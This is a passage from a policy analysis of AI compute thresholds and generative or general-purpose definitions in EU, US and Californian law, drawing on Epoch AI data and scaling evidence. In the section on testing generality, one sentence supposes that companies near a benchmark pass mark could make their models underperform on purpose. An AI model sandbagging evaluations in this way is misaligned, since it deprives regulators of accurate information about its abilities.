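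Many of the compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates 9 of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10, including all three video generators, as speculative. When a developer disclosed too little, the researchers often estimated a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models whose compute they knew. For video generators, they compared output quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. They could not rule out that another 22 models had exceeded the threshold. These errors affect the number of models above the threshold more than the mix of types, because what a model does is seldom in doubt.

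If the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP were a random sample, the fact that all of them are generative would imply, with 95% confidence, that less than about 9% of all models above that threshold are not. For the three models above 10^26 FLOP, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63%. Confidence that a model above 10^26 FLOP is generative therefore has to come mainly from the models between the two thresholds and from the arguments about data, returns and money.

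The 33 are not a random sample, however.

### Models that nobody has disclosed

Epoch AI looks for large models in leaderboards, online repositories, press releases and news in many languages. For models above 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, and then searched the rankings on common language tests. These methods are good for finding chatbots but could miss an advertising company's internal ranking model, which has no public test scores or download page and may never appear in a press release.

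Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, warns that the search for models may have missed proprietary and secret ones. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of AI systems by domain* (2025) has a category for recommendation systems. Its *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain* (2025), which covers only models above 10^23 FLOP, has no such category, though it has one called "Other". Recommendation systems may seldom reach that size, or their owners may seldom disclose the ones that do.

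Recommenders are the hardest case for the argument. Users' clicks provide plentiful labels, and the market is large enough to repay the cost of training. Companies also retrain these models constantly on new behaviour, which matters if a law counts cumulative compute. A recommender trained with a hypothetical 10^22 FLOP a day would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three years without any single large run.

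There are reasons to think that few non-generative systems had crossed the threshold by 2025. Traditional recommenders keep most of their parameters in huge lookup tables and use only a tiny part of them for each prediction, so they perform few operations for their size. It would also take many undisclosed non-generative models to overturn the conclusion that a system above the threshold is probably generative. With 33 known generative models, 8 undisclosed exceptions would reduce the generative share to 80%, and 33 would reduce it to half. To reach 33, each of the seven companies whose releases Epoch AI reviewed most closely would have had to train about five.

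Driving software raises a similar doubt, since cars record enormous amounts of video along with the human driver's actions. But some developers use the video to train models to predict the camera's next frames. Such a model can produce footage of roads that do not exist, so it is generative even if the company sells only the driving software.

A rule requiring companies to report every model above a compute threshold, whatever its type, would show how many such models exist. The current EU and Californian rules cover only general-purpose or foundation models, so a company does not have to report a large recommender system.

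### Other ways to use 10^25 operations

Generalisations of this kind can fail quickly. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP in the data of Rahman and colleagues were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 and which used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. Someone looking at the record in 2018 could have concluded that very large models play games. The next model at a similar scale was Meena, a Google chatbot, in 2020. The researchers found no later game-playing model of that size, and language models have dominated since 2021.

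Today's record also covers only a few years, but it includes many more cases, from many competing developers, and the reasons behind the pattern are better understood. In 2018, there were two models from one laboratory. Most of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP come from companies that chose their methods separately and could have chosen others. These companies also copy each other, though, so the models are not fully independent evidence.

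The most likely technical challenge comes from predictive training that does not produce a generative model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that a model should learn to predict an abstract summary of the missing part of an image or video, rather than the missing part itself. Such a model can learn from unlabelled data, like a language model, so it satisfies the premise about training targets, but it cannot directly produce a picture. If this approach proved better than generative pretraining for understanding the physical world, developers could use 10^26 FLOP to train powerful, general models that could not generate anything without an added component to turn the summaries back into pictures or text.

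Robotics faces a shortage of data. Rahman and colleagues note that developers of robotic systems typically have to gather their own data sets, while developers of language models can start with public ones. Cheap simulators or large fleets of working robots could end this shortage. In the meantime, developers can get by with less robot data by training an existing vision-language model to output movements. The resulting system controls a robot, but most of its training compute went into generative pretraining.

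Large biological models would probably fit the generalisation better than large robotics models. A model that learns to predict the next amino acid in a protein is trained in the same way as a language model, with a different alphabet, and can then write new proteins. If biological models grew a hundredfold, many of them would still be generative by training and by ability. Whether a law written with text and pictures in mind would cover them depends on its wording.

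### When reinforcement learning takes a larger share

Pretraining used to account for almost all the compute used to train a language model, so calling the model generative described nearly all of its training. Reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using much more of it in post-training in the same few months that reasoning models appeared. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that reinforcement learning used almost as much compute as pretraining for xAI's Grok 4, and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5. The companies have not published the split, so this estimate is an informed guess.

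Pretraining also stopped growing for a time at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Had the earlier trend continued, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

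Reinforcement learning weakens the claim about training method. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.5 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but the pretraining alone is not, and more than half of the operations were not used to predict existing data. Reinforcement learning also weakens the premise that a run of this size needs trillions of tokens of collected text, because the model writes much of its own training material.

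The claim about ability still holds, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards attempts that are themselves generated text, such as a proof, a program or a series of commands, so a model that could not generate would produce nothing to reward. Second, reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10^100 of writing a particular 20-token answer. Even if a trillion different answers were acceptable, its chance would be only one in 10^88, so in practice it would never earn a reward to learn from. Pretraining solves this problem by making the model likely to write sensible text. OpenAI still describes pretraining as the usual first phase, but adds that newer methods can blur the line between phases.

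The claim about the product becomes even weaker as developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models that carry out tasks, such as operating a computer or repairing software. Customers pay for the finished task, and although the model generates text at every step, they might see none of it.

A developer could in principle skip pretraining, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games. That worked because Go has fixed rules, a limited choice of moves and a clear winner, so even random play produces wins and losses to learn from. Writing a legal brief or running a business has no such rules, but a developer can train a system for these tasks without them by starting from a pretrained model.

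## Writing the generative condition and testing it on cases

Nearly every known model above 10^25 FLOP can generate text, images or video, so adding the word "generative" to a definition would exclude few of them. The condition matters more at 10^23 FLOP, where about a tenth of the models Epoch AI counted were not language models. At any threshold, the condition also determines whether the law will cover the next non-generative model above it.

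Drafters have defined the systems they want to cover in three ways. Executive Order 14110 used compute alone, requiring reports on any model above 10^26 operations, and California's vetoed SB 1047 added only a condition about cost. The European Commission's guidelines combine compute with an ability to generate certain outputs. California's SB 53 combines compute with generality, the ability to do many different things.

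### How the Commission chose its criterion

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to a wide range of tasks. The European Commission thought it infeasible to list them and wanted a test that small companies could easily apply, so its rule of thumb instead counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

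The criterion is based on two recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. One associates generality with having at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data, and training compute combines both in a single number. The other gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they allow "flexible generation of content", and the criterion's list of outputs reflects this.

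Language comes first on the list because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Language here includes speech and computer code. The Commission concedes that image and video generators usually have narrower abilities, but includes them because they can make many kinds of images and video for many purposes. A song generator can also make many kinds of song, yet the Commission treats songwriting as one narrow task.

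In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, on the grounds that training a model with a billion parameters typically took about that much. The Commission later decided that several of the models behind this estimate were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Commercial developers used more data, so the Commission raised the threshold to 10^23.

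Under the formula C ≈ 6PD, a language model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens, and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The final threshold of 10^23 FLOP therefore excludes many models of the size the recital mentions.

The draft covered models that generate "text and/or images", so a model trained only on speech did not meet the criterion even if it matched a text model on benchmarks. The final version added speech. It also replaced "images" with "text-to-image", which should exclude a program that only sharpens photographs. But under the guidelines, such a program still meets the criterion because it "can generate images", and is excluded for being narrow instead. This explanation was probably left over from the draft.

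### Why the criterion is only indicative

The European Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's own test is breadth, so the rules can exclude a narrow model above the threshold and cover a broad one below it.

The guidelines call such cases exceptional, but in six of their nine examples of models outside the rules, the Commission finds that the model meets the criterion and excludes it anyway because its abilities are narrow. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky as calling the passage on narrow models "probably the most important part" of the guidelines. The exclusion matters to a company with a large speech model, for example, because it frees the company from all the duties for general-purpose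 models.

The April draft presumed that a model above the threshold was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary, and that a model below it was not. The final text has no such presumption, so a developer can decide for itself that its model is narrow and need not tell anyone.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, both date the guidelines to 18 July 2025. A legal update from Mondaq (2026) gives 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revision. A University of Trento summary, BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), describes the same criterion but gives November 2025, perhaps the date of formal adoption. The Commission intends to update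 the guidelines, so a drafter who borrows the number should check for a newer version.

### Legal definitions of generative AI

The AI Act's list of defined terms, as adopted in 2024, does not include generative AI. California defines it in AB 2013, a 2024 law on the disclosure of training data, and China defines it in its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services offered to the public. Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, also defined it.

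| Text | Term | Key words | Must the system generate content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital | Large generative AI models | "flexible generation of content" | It is an example of a general-purpose model, not a condition |
| Executive Order 14110 | Generative AI | "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" | Yes |
| California AB 2013 | Generative artificial intelligence | "can generate derived synthetic content" | Yes |
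| China's Interim Measures | Generative AI technology | "have the ability to generate content" (in translation) | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110 | Dual-use foundation model | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | No |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model | "designed for generality of output" | Not expressly |

Under the US order and AB 2013, a generative AI system's output has to resemble the data the system learned from. The Chinese definition requires only an ability to produce content such as text, images, audio or video.

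The resemblance requirement can cover systems that few people would call generative. A weather model learns from past weather maps and produces new maps with the same structure, and a protein model learns from known proteins and produces new sequences that resemble them. Whether the US definition covers either model depends on the meaning of "content". The US order extended the term to "other digital content", which is open to interpretation. A drafter who wants to exclude weather forecasts should list the outputs that count, as the Commission did.

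The US definitions of the most powerful models do not mention generation. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its broad training data, wide applicability and high performance at tasks that threaten security. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also rely on breadth. A model with general outputs can nearly always generate text, so these laws cover the same chatbots as a generative definition would. They would also cover a broadly capable model that produced something else.

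### Nine cases

To compare the three approaches, suppose a law is meant to cover broadly capable models and sets its threshold at 10^23 FLOP. Each system below took 10^24 FLOP to train, except the small image generator, which took 5 × 10^22. The last column shows whether a law with that aim should cover the system.

| System | Compute alone | Compute and the Commission's outputs | Compute and generality | Should the law cover it? |
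|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| Speech transcriber | Covered | Covered | Not covered | No |
| Image upscaler | Covered | Not covered on the wording, covered on the Commission's reasoning | Not covered | No |
| Weather model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Game player | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Protein model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No, unless the law also targets biological weapons |
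| Recommender | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |
| Robot-control model | Covered | Covered only if it can still produce language | Covered if it can do many kinds of task | Yes, if its abilities are broad |
| Small image generator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No |

A test based on compute alone misclassifies six of the nine cases: the transcriber, the upscaler, the weather model, the game player, the protein model and the recommender. These errors are less serious at higher thresholds. A rule set at 10^25 FLOP would have caught no known system of these kinds by mid-2025. The errors are also less serious if the only duty is to notify a regulator.

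The Commission's list of outputs removes most of these errors but still covers the transcriber, because a transcript is text. The ability to generate text is a poor sign of breadth when the text can only repeat what somebody said. A drafter could exclude systems that only convert their input into another form, but a translation model would raise the same difficulty, because it produces new text in another language while its task is just as narrow.

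The criterion has the opposite weakness when applied to the robot-control model. Suppose a developer takes a model that understands text and pictures and trains it to control a robot's arms, and the robot can cook, clean and repair machines but never speaks. The criterion covers the model if the developer only switched off its text output, because it can still generate language. If further training has destroyed that ability, the criterion does not cover the model, even though the robot can do more kinds of work than most chatbots. The Commission could still treat the model as general-purpose under its exception for broad abilities.

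This case also shows why the wording should refer to the model's abilities, not the product. Otherwise, a company could avoid the law by hiding the text output behind an interface that accepts only button presses. The US order dealt with a similar problem by covering models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, and a drafter could apply the same words to generation or generality.

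Both narrower drafts exclude protein models, which suits a law about breadth but not one against biological weapons. Widening the definition of "generative" to cover protein sequences might also bring in weather models. A separate condition for models trained on biological data, like the one in Executive Order 14110, is clearer, since the danger comes from the biological information the model has learned.

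A recommender system can influence what hundreds of millions of people read, but most safety duties for powerful models, such as testing whether a model helps people build weapons, would make little sense for it. The EU regulates the recommender systems of large platforms through the Digital Services Act. A legislature without such a law might define powerful AI by compute alone to include recommender systems, but it would then have to write duties that suit them.

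Generality gives the right answer in every row, partly because the last column uses generality as its standard. Its disadvantage is that it requires judgment. A developer can count operations and see whether a model produces text, but two honest developers may disagree about what counts as a wide range of tasks.

The AI Office got this judgment wrong in its April draft, which suggested that a model trained only on code might fall outside the rules because coding was a narrow set of tasks. A model that writes programs can also analyse data, control other software or look for security flaws. Whether coding counts as one task or thousands depends on how finely the drafter divides it. The Commission dropped the example from the final guidelines.

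### Duties that follow from the label

Systems classed as generative usually face rules about content, which address different harms from cyberattacks or biological weapons. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act- Final Guidelines on Transparency Obligations under Article 50* (2026), this is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, manipulation and misinformation. Companies and others that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the images or recordings are artificial.

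These duties do not depend on compute. They have applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*, 2026). They exempt standard editing, such as correcting spelling. Since 2 December the EU has also banned systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq reports that the ban covers providers that market systems for making such images or without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and people who use systems to make them.

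These rules are meant for systems like the small image generator in the table. It poses little risk of helping anyone build a weapon, but it can produce a convincing fake photograph of a politician. No compute threshold in the table covers it, and a content-marking rule that began at 10^23 FLOP would exempt it.

Copyright duties have a different basis, which is the training data. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, even if the model is open-source. The Commission's reason is that developers often train these models on vast amounts of text, images and video that may include protected works. That concern would apply equally to a classifier trained on copyrighted photographs.

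Enforcement already reflects these differences. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests that the AI Office sent in August 2026. One concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Whether a company publishes a summary does not show whether its model is dangerous or well guarded against theft.

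A law that defines powerful AI as "generative AI trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" and attaches every duty to that definition would therefore exempt most image generators from marking duties because they are too small. It would also exempt a broadly capable system from safety tests if its developer could show that it does not generate content. The law could avoid both problems by using one definition based on output for marking and another based on compute and generality for safety.

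### Testing generality directly

If a law needs to identify generality, a regulator could try to measure it. Burden and colleagues proposed a method in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The method first excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This step alone would probably remove the transcriber, the upscaler, the weather model, the game player and the recommender from the table above.

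The remaining models take tests in four areas: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and reasoning with logic or numbers. The tests must suit the model's inputs and outputs, so a speech model can show its reasoning aloud. Burden and colleagues chose these areas from a list of 14 abilities derived partly from the psychology of human intelligence. They left out physical skills, so a robot that can cook would also have to show that it can reason.

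They recommend a collection of more than 16,000 questions. A language model rates how much of each ability a question requires, using written rules that human reviewers have checked. The evaluator then calculates a score for each ability:

1. Group the questions by the level of that ability they require.
2. Discard questions that require a higher level of some other ability, since a model might fail those for an unrelated reason.
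3. Find the level at which the model answers half of the remaining questions correctly. That level is its score.

The evaluator can then average the scores, or require a minimum score in, say, three of the four areas. Burden and colleagues leave the pass mark to the authorities. When they tried several pass marks on 15 language models, the choice of pass mark mattered much more than the type of average.

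They suggest that 4.0 fits well because it includes models that people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. But in their own results GPT-4o averages 3.90, so it would fail. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about four times as much computation as the EU's systemic-risk threshold, scores 3.73 and would also fail. A model with only 14 billion parameters, which learned from the outputs of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores 4.13 and would pass.

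Lowering the pass mark to 3.5 would let GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B pass, but also a 7-billion-parameter relative of the DeepSeek-trained model, which scored 3.68. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, would still fail with 2.30, although people used it for tasks as varied as writing poems and programming.

The scores measure the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, but the Act's definition also requires a wide range of tasks. A model that does a thousand ordinary tasks fairly well may score lower than one trained intensively to reason. Burden and colleagues hope to calibrate the scale against people, so that about one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and so on. A pass mark of 4.0 would then require a level that one person in 10,000 reaches, far above the normal meaning of "competently".

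Calibration would be hard at the top of the scale. Confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take about 100,000 participants, so the researchers would have to extrapolate from easier questions. Any company near the pass mark would also have a reason to make its model underperform. The AI Office concluded in April 2025 that benchmarks were still too immature to decide which models are general-purpose, though the Commission did not rule out using them later.

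For now, the study's first step may be more useful to a drafter than its scores. A requirement that a model can follow instructions for a wide range of tasks is easier to check than an average score, and it fits the cases better than a list of outputs. It would cover a robot that obeys spoken requests and exclude a system that only transcribes. An image generator would remain borderline because it accepts almost any description but always produces a picture.

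### The objection from technological neutrality

Some lawyers and economists object to naming a technology in the law at all. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) that the Commission "broke with technological neutrality" when it used compute to identify general-purpose models. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published the paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters but bear no responsibility for its conclusions.

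Technological neutrality has three meanings in their account. A law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, it should last as technology changes, and it should not steer innovation towards a particular design. A compute threshold fails the first if two models have the same abilities but only one took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. It may also fail the second, since developers now get more from smaller models through distillation, better data and reinforcement learning.

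Their best example is the EU's 2002 definition of an electronic communications service, which depended on whether the service mainly conveyed signals over a network. The definition looked neutral, but it turned out not to cover internet calling services such as Skype. Traditional phone companies therefore had obligations that their online competitors did not, and they complained about this for years until the EU changed the definition.

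A list of outputs could become outdated in the same way. "Text-to-image" describes how most people used image generators in 2025, but the literal words would exclude a model that makes pictures only from sketches or spoken requests. The list is still more neutral than the operation count in that it describes what a model does and leaves developers free to choose how to train it.

Meyers and colleagues also object that a proxy leads companies and officials to spend their time working out whether a model crosses the threshold instead of whether it is general or risky. Companies may also look for ways to stay below the threshold. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a neutral alternative that is easier to measure and harder to manipulate, although it is known only after release.

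They allow exceptions to neutrality, writing that a technology-specific test may be justified if it is a reasonable proxy for risk, if firms could otherwise exploit vague wording, or if officials need a rule they can administer. They also recommend keeping legislation general and putting technical details in guidance that regulators can revise quickly. The 10^23 criterion follows that advice fairly closely, because it is in non-binding guidelines and the Act's broader definition takes precedence over it. Their objection is stronger against the 10^25 presumption, which is in the Act itself and takes a formal procedure to change.

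The Act's history also gives a reason to doubt that neutral wording is enough. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in 2021 that the Commission's original, use-based proposal did not provide for general-purpose models, which span its categories of use. The neutral text needed separate rules for models before it became law.

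A drafter can limit the damage from ageing by making generality the legal test and using compute and language generation as grounds for presuming it. The clause might cover "a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, or could easily be modified to do so", and presume that a model qualifies if it exceeds a stated number of operations and can generate language. The developer of a large transcription model could rebut the presumption by sending the regulator a short description of what the model does. This would take little effort, and it would prevent companies from quietly deciding that their own models are too narrow for the law. The regulator could also designate models that the presumption misses, such as a broadly capable robot model that generates no language or a small model with unexpectedly wide abilities.

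## Where compute and capability come apart

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is highly capable. Researchers have good evidence that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but developers can now make a model more capable without a matching increase in training computation. They can improve the training methods, add reinforcement learning, use more computation each time the model runs, or train it on the outputs of a stronger model.

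### The evidence for a link

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, and the programming podcast CoRecursive uses their curves to explain why buying more chips worked. As error fell, new abilities appeared. In OpenAI's account, GPT-2 was arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently, and GPT-4 could reason productively step by step. Each model took a much larger training run than the one before.

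In a 2025 analysis written with contributors to Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Between models that are closer in size, the link between compute and ability is much looser. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared models' pretraining loss (their prediction error before any reinforcement learning) with their scores on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data, so their losses are not comparable.

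| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points, more than twice the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

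Kaplan used these models to argue against relying on loss alone, so they show how far loss and ability can diverge but don't establish how far they usually do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that the index scores come from tests with different settings. The index also has no natural unit, so ten points at the bottom may represent a different gain from ten points at the top. Even so, a 22-point gap is too large for test settings alone to explain.

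### Better methods

One way to raise algorithmic efficiency is to improve the optimiser, the rule for turning training errors into changes to the parameters. According to a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a newer optimiser called Muon roughly halves the compute a model needs. The comment also compares open model families, starting with Google DeepMind's Gopher from 2021, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. It reports a more than tenfold reduction in compute without distillation or synthetic data.

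The faster algorithms improve, the faster capability rises at a fixed compute threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an earlier study which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 16 in three years.

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved every nine months since then, a 10^25 FLOP run in December 2026 would match a 2023 run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about three times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest run of 2023. At that rate, a developer could now match Gemini Ultra with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

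Researchers have also measured much faster gains on small models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to 4o4-ai's summary, *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. This is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, so training time halved about every 4.4 months.

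| Compute for the same performance halves every | After three years, 10^25 FLOP buys what once took | After three years, matching an old 10^25 FLOP model takes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 9 months | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6 months | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 4.4 months (the speedrun) | 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last row probably overstates the gain for large models. The contest measures time, so some of the gain may come from keeping the chips busier rather than from doing less arithmetic. METR also warns that the record contains only ideas that worked, and that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion.

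Small experiments can also miss gains, because many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. No single rate can therefore describe progress at every scale, and a regulator would need data from the largest developers to know the rate that matters for its threshold.

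IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports a statement on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models took much less, and they include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits many of the recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much.

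McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute. When a model's compute is undisclosed, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. This method is likely to overestimate compute for developers with unusually efficient methods, who get high scores from fewer operations. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 may therefore be too high.

### Reinforcement learning

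When the EU drafted its threshold, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI argues that operations used after pretraining can add far more ability than those used in pretraining. Pretraining gives a model many skills that it uses unreliably, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches it to use them more reliably. The model also learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

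Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made from it:

- On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%.
- On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 50% to 95%.
- The additional training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from o1 computing for longer before it answers, not from reinforcement learning.

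DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because the scores come from one model at two points in its training. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

A small amount of reinforcement learning can cause a compute threshold to pick out the less capable of two models. Suppose one developer pretrains a model with 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 6 × 10^23 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.8 × 10^24. Another pretrains with 1.1 × 10^25 and stops. EU law presumes that only the second model is among the most capable, although the first probably reasons much better.

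This distortion should shrink as reinforcement learning uses more compute. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning compute cannot grow that fast for long. If it started at 10% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would equal pretraining compute after four months and be 100 times as large after a year. The forum estimate for Grok 4 puts the two almost level in 2025. In late 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". When the two stages use about the same compute, reinforcement learning doubles the legal total, so a threshold that includes it reflects the extra training much better than it did for o1.

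Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gave AI a one-time boost or started a lasting change. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. It found that a separate trend for reasoning models fit best, with a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that the main cause was probably AI's help with research. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects the simpler cause that Anthropic had begun large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done earlier. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in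 late 2025. Each company had one such change, which fits this explanation.

If nostalgebraist is right, legislators could correct for the change once. If METR is right, capability per operation will keep rising faster, and any fixed threshold will become outdated sooner than past rates suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

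### Ability bought at run time

A user can make a finished model more capable by spending more computation on each task. The model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and keep the best one. Suppose it solves a problem in only 0.3% of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.003)^n

which is about 95% for 1,000 attempts. The method works well for software, where tests can check the result, and for mathematics, where a proof checker can. It helps much less with tasks whose results are hard to judge.

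The extra computation is small compared with the computation used in training. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token, so 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of 10^25. At Clark's working speed for an H100 chip, that is about 69 hours on one chip, or $140 at $2 an hour. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, so the actual cost could be several times higher, but many companies and some individuals could still afford it.

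Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging rules and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that searches and reasons at length. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get advanced abilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra inference, which is the only one that involves no training.

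The software around a model also affects its capabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to files, databases and other tools. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools than without them. Neither gain required more training, so a regulator who tests only the bare model could underestimate what customers can do with it.

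A count taken before release can't include the computation users will buy afterward, because nobody knows how much that will be. A regulator can allow for it in later tests by giving the model plenty of time, many attempts and the tools a determined user would have.

### Learning from a stronger model

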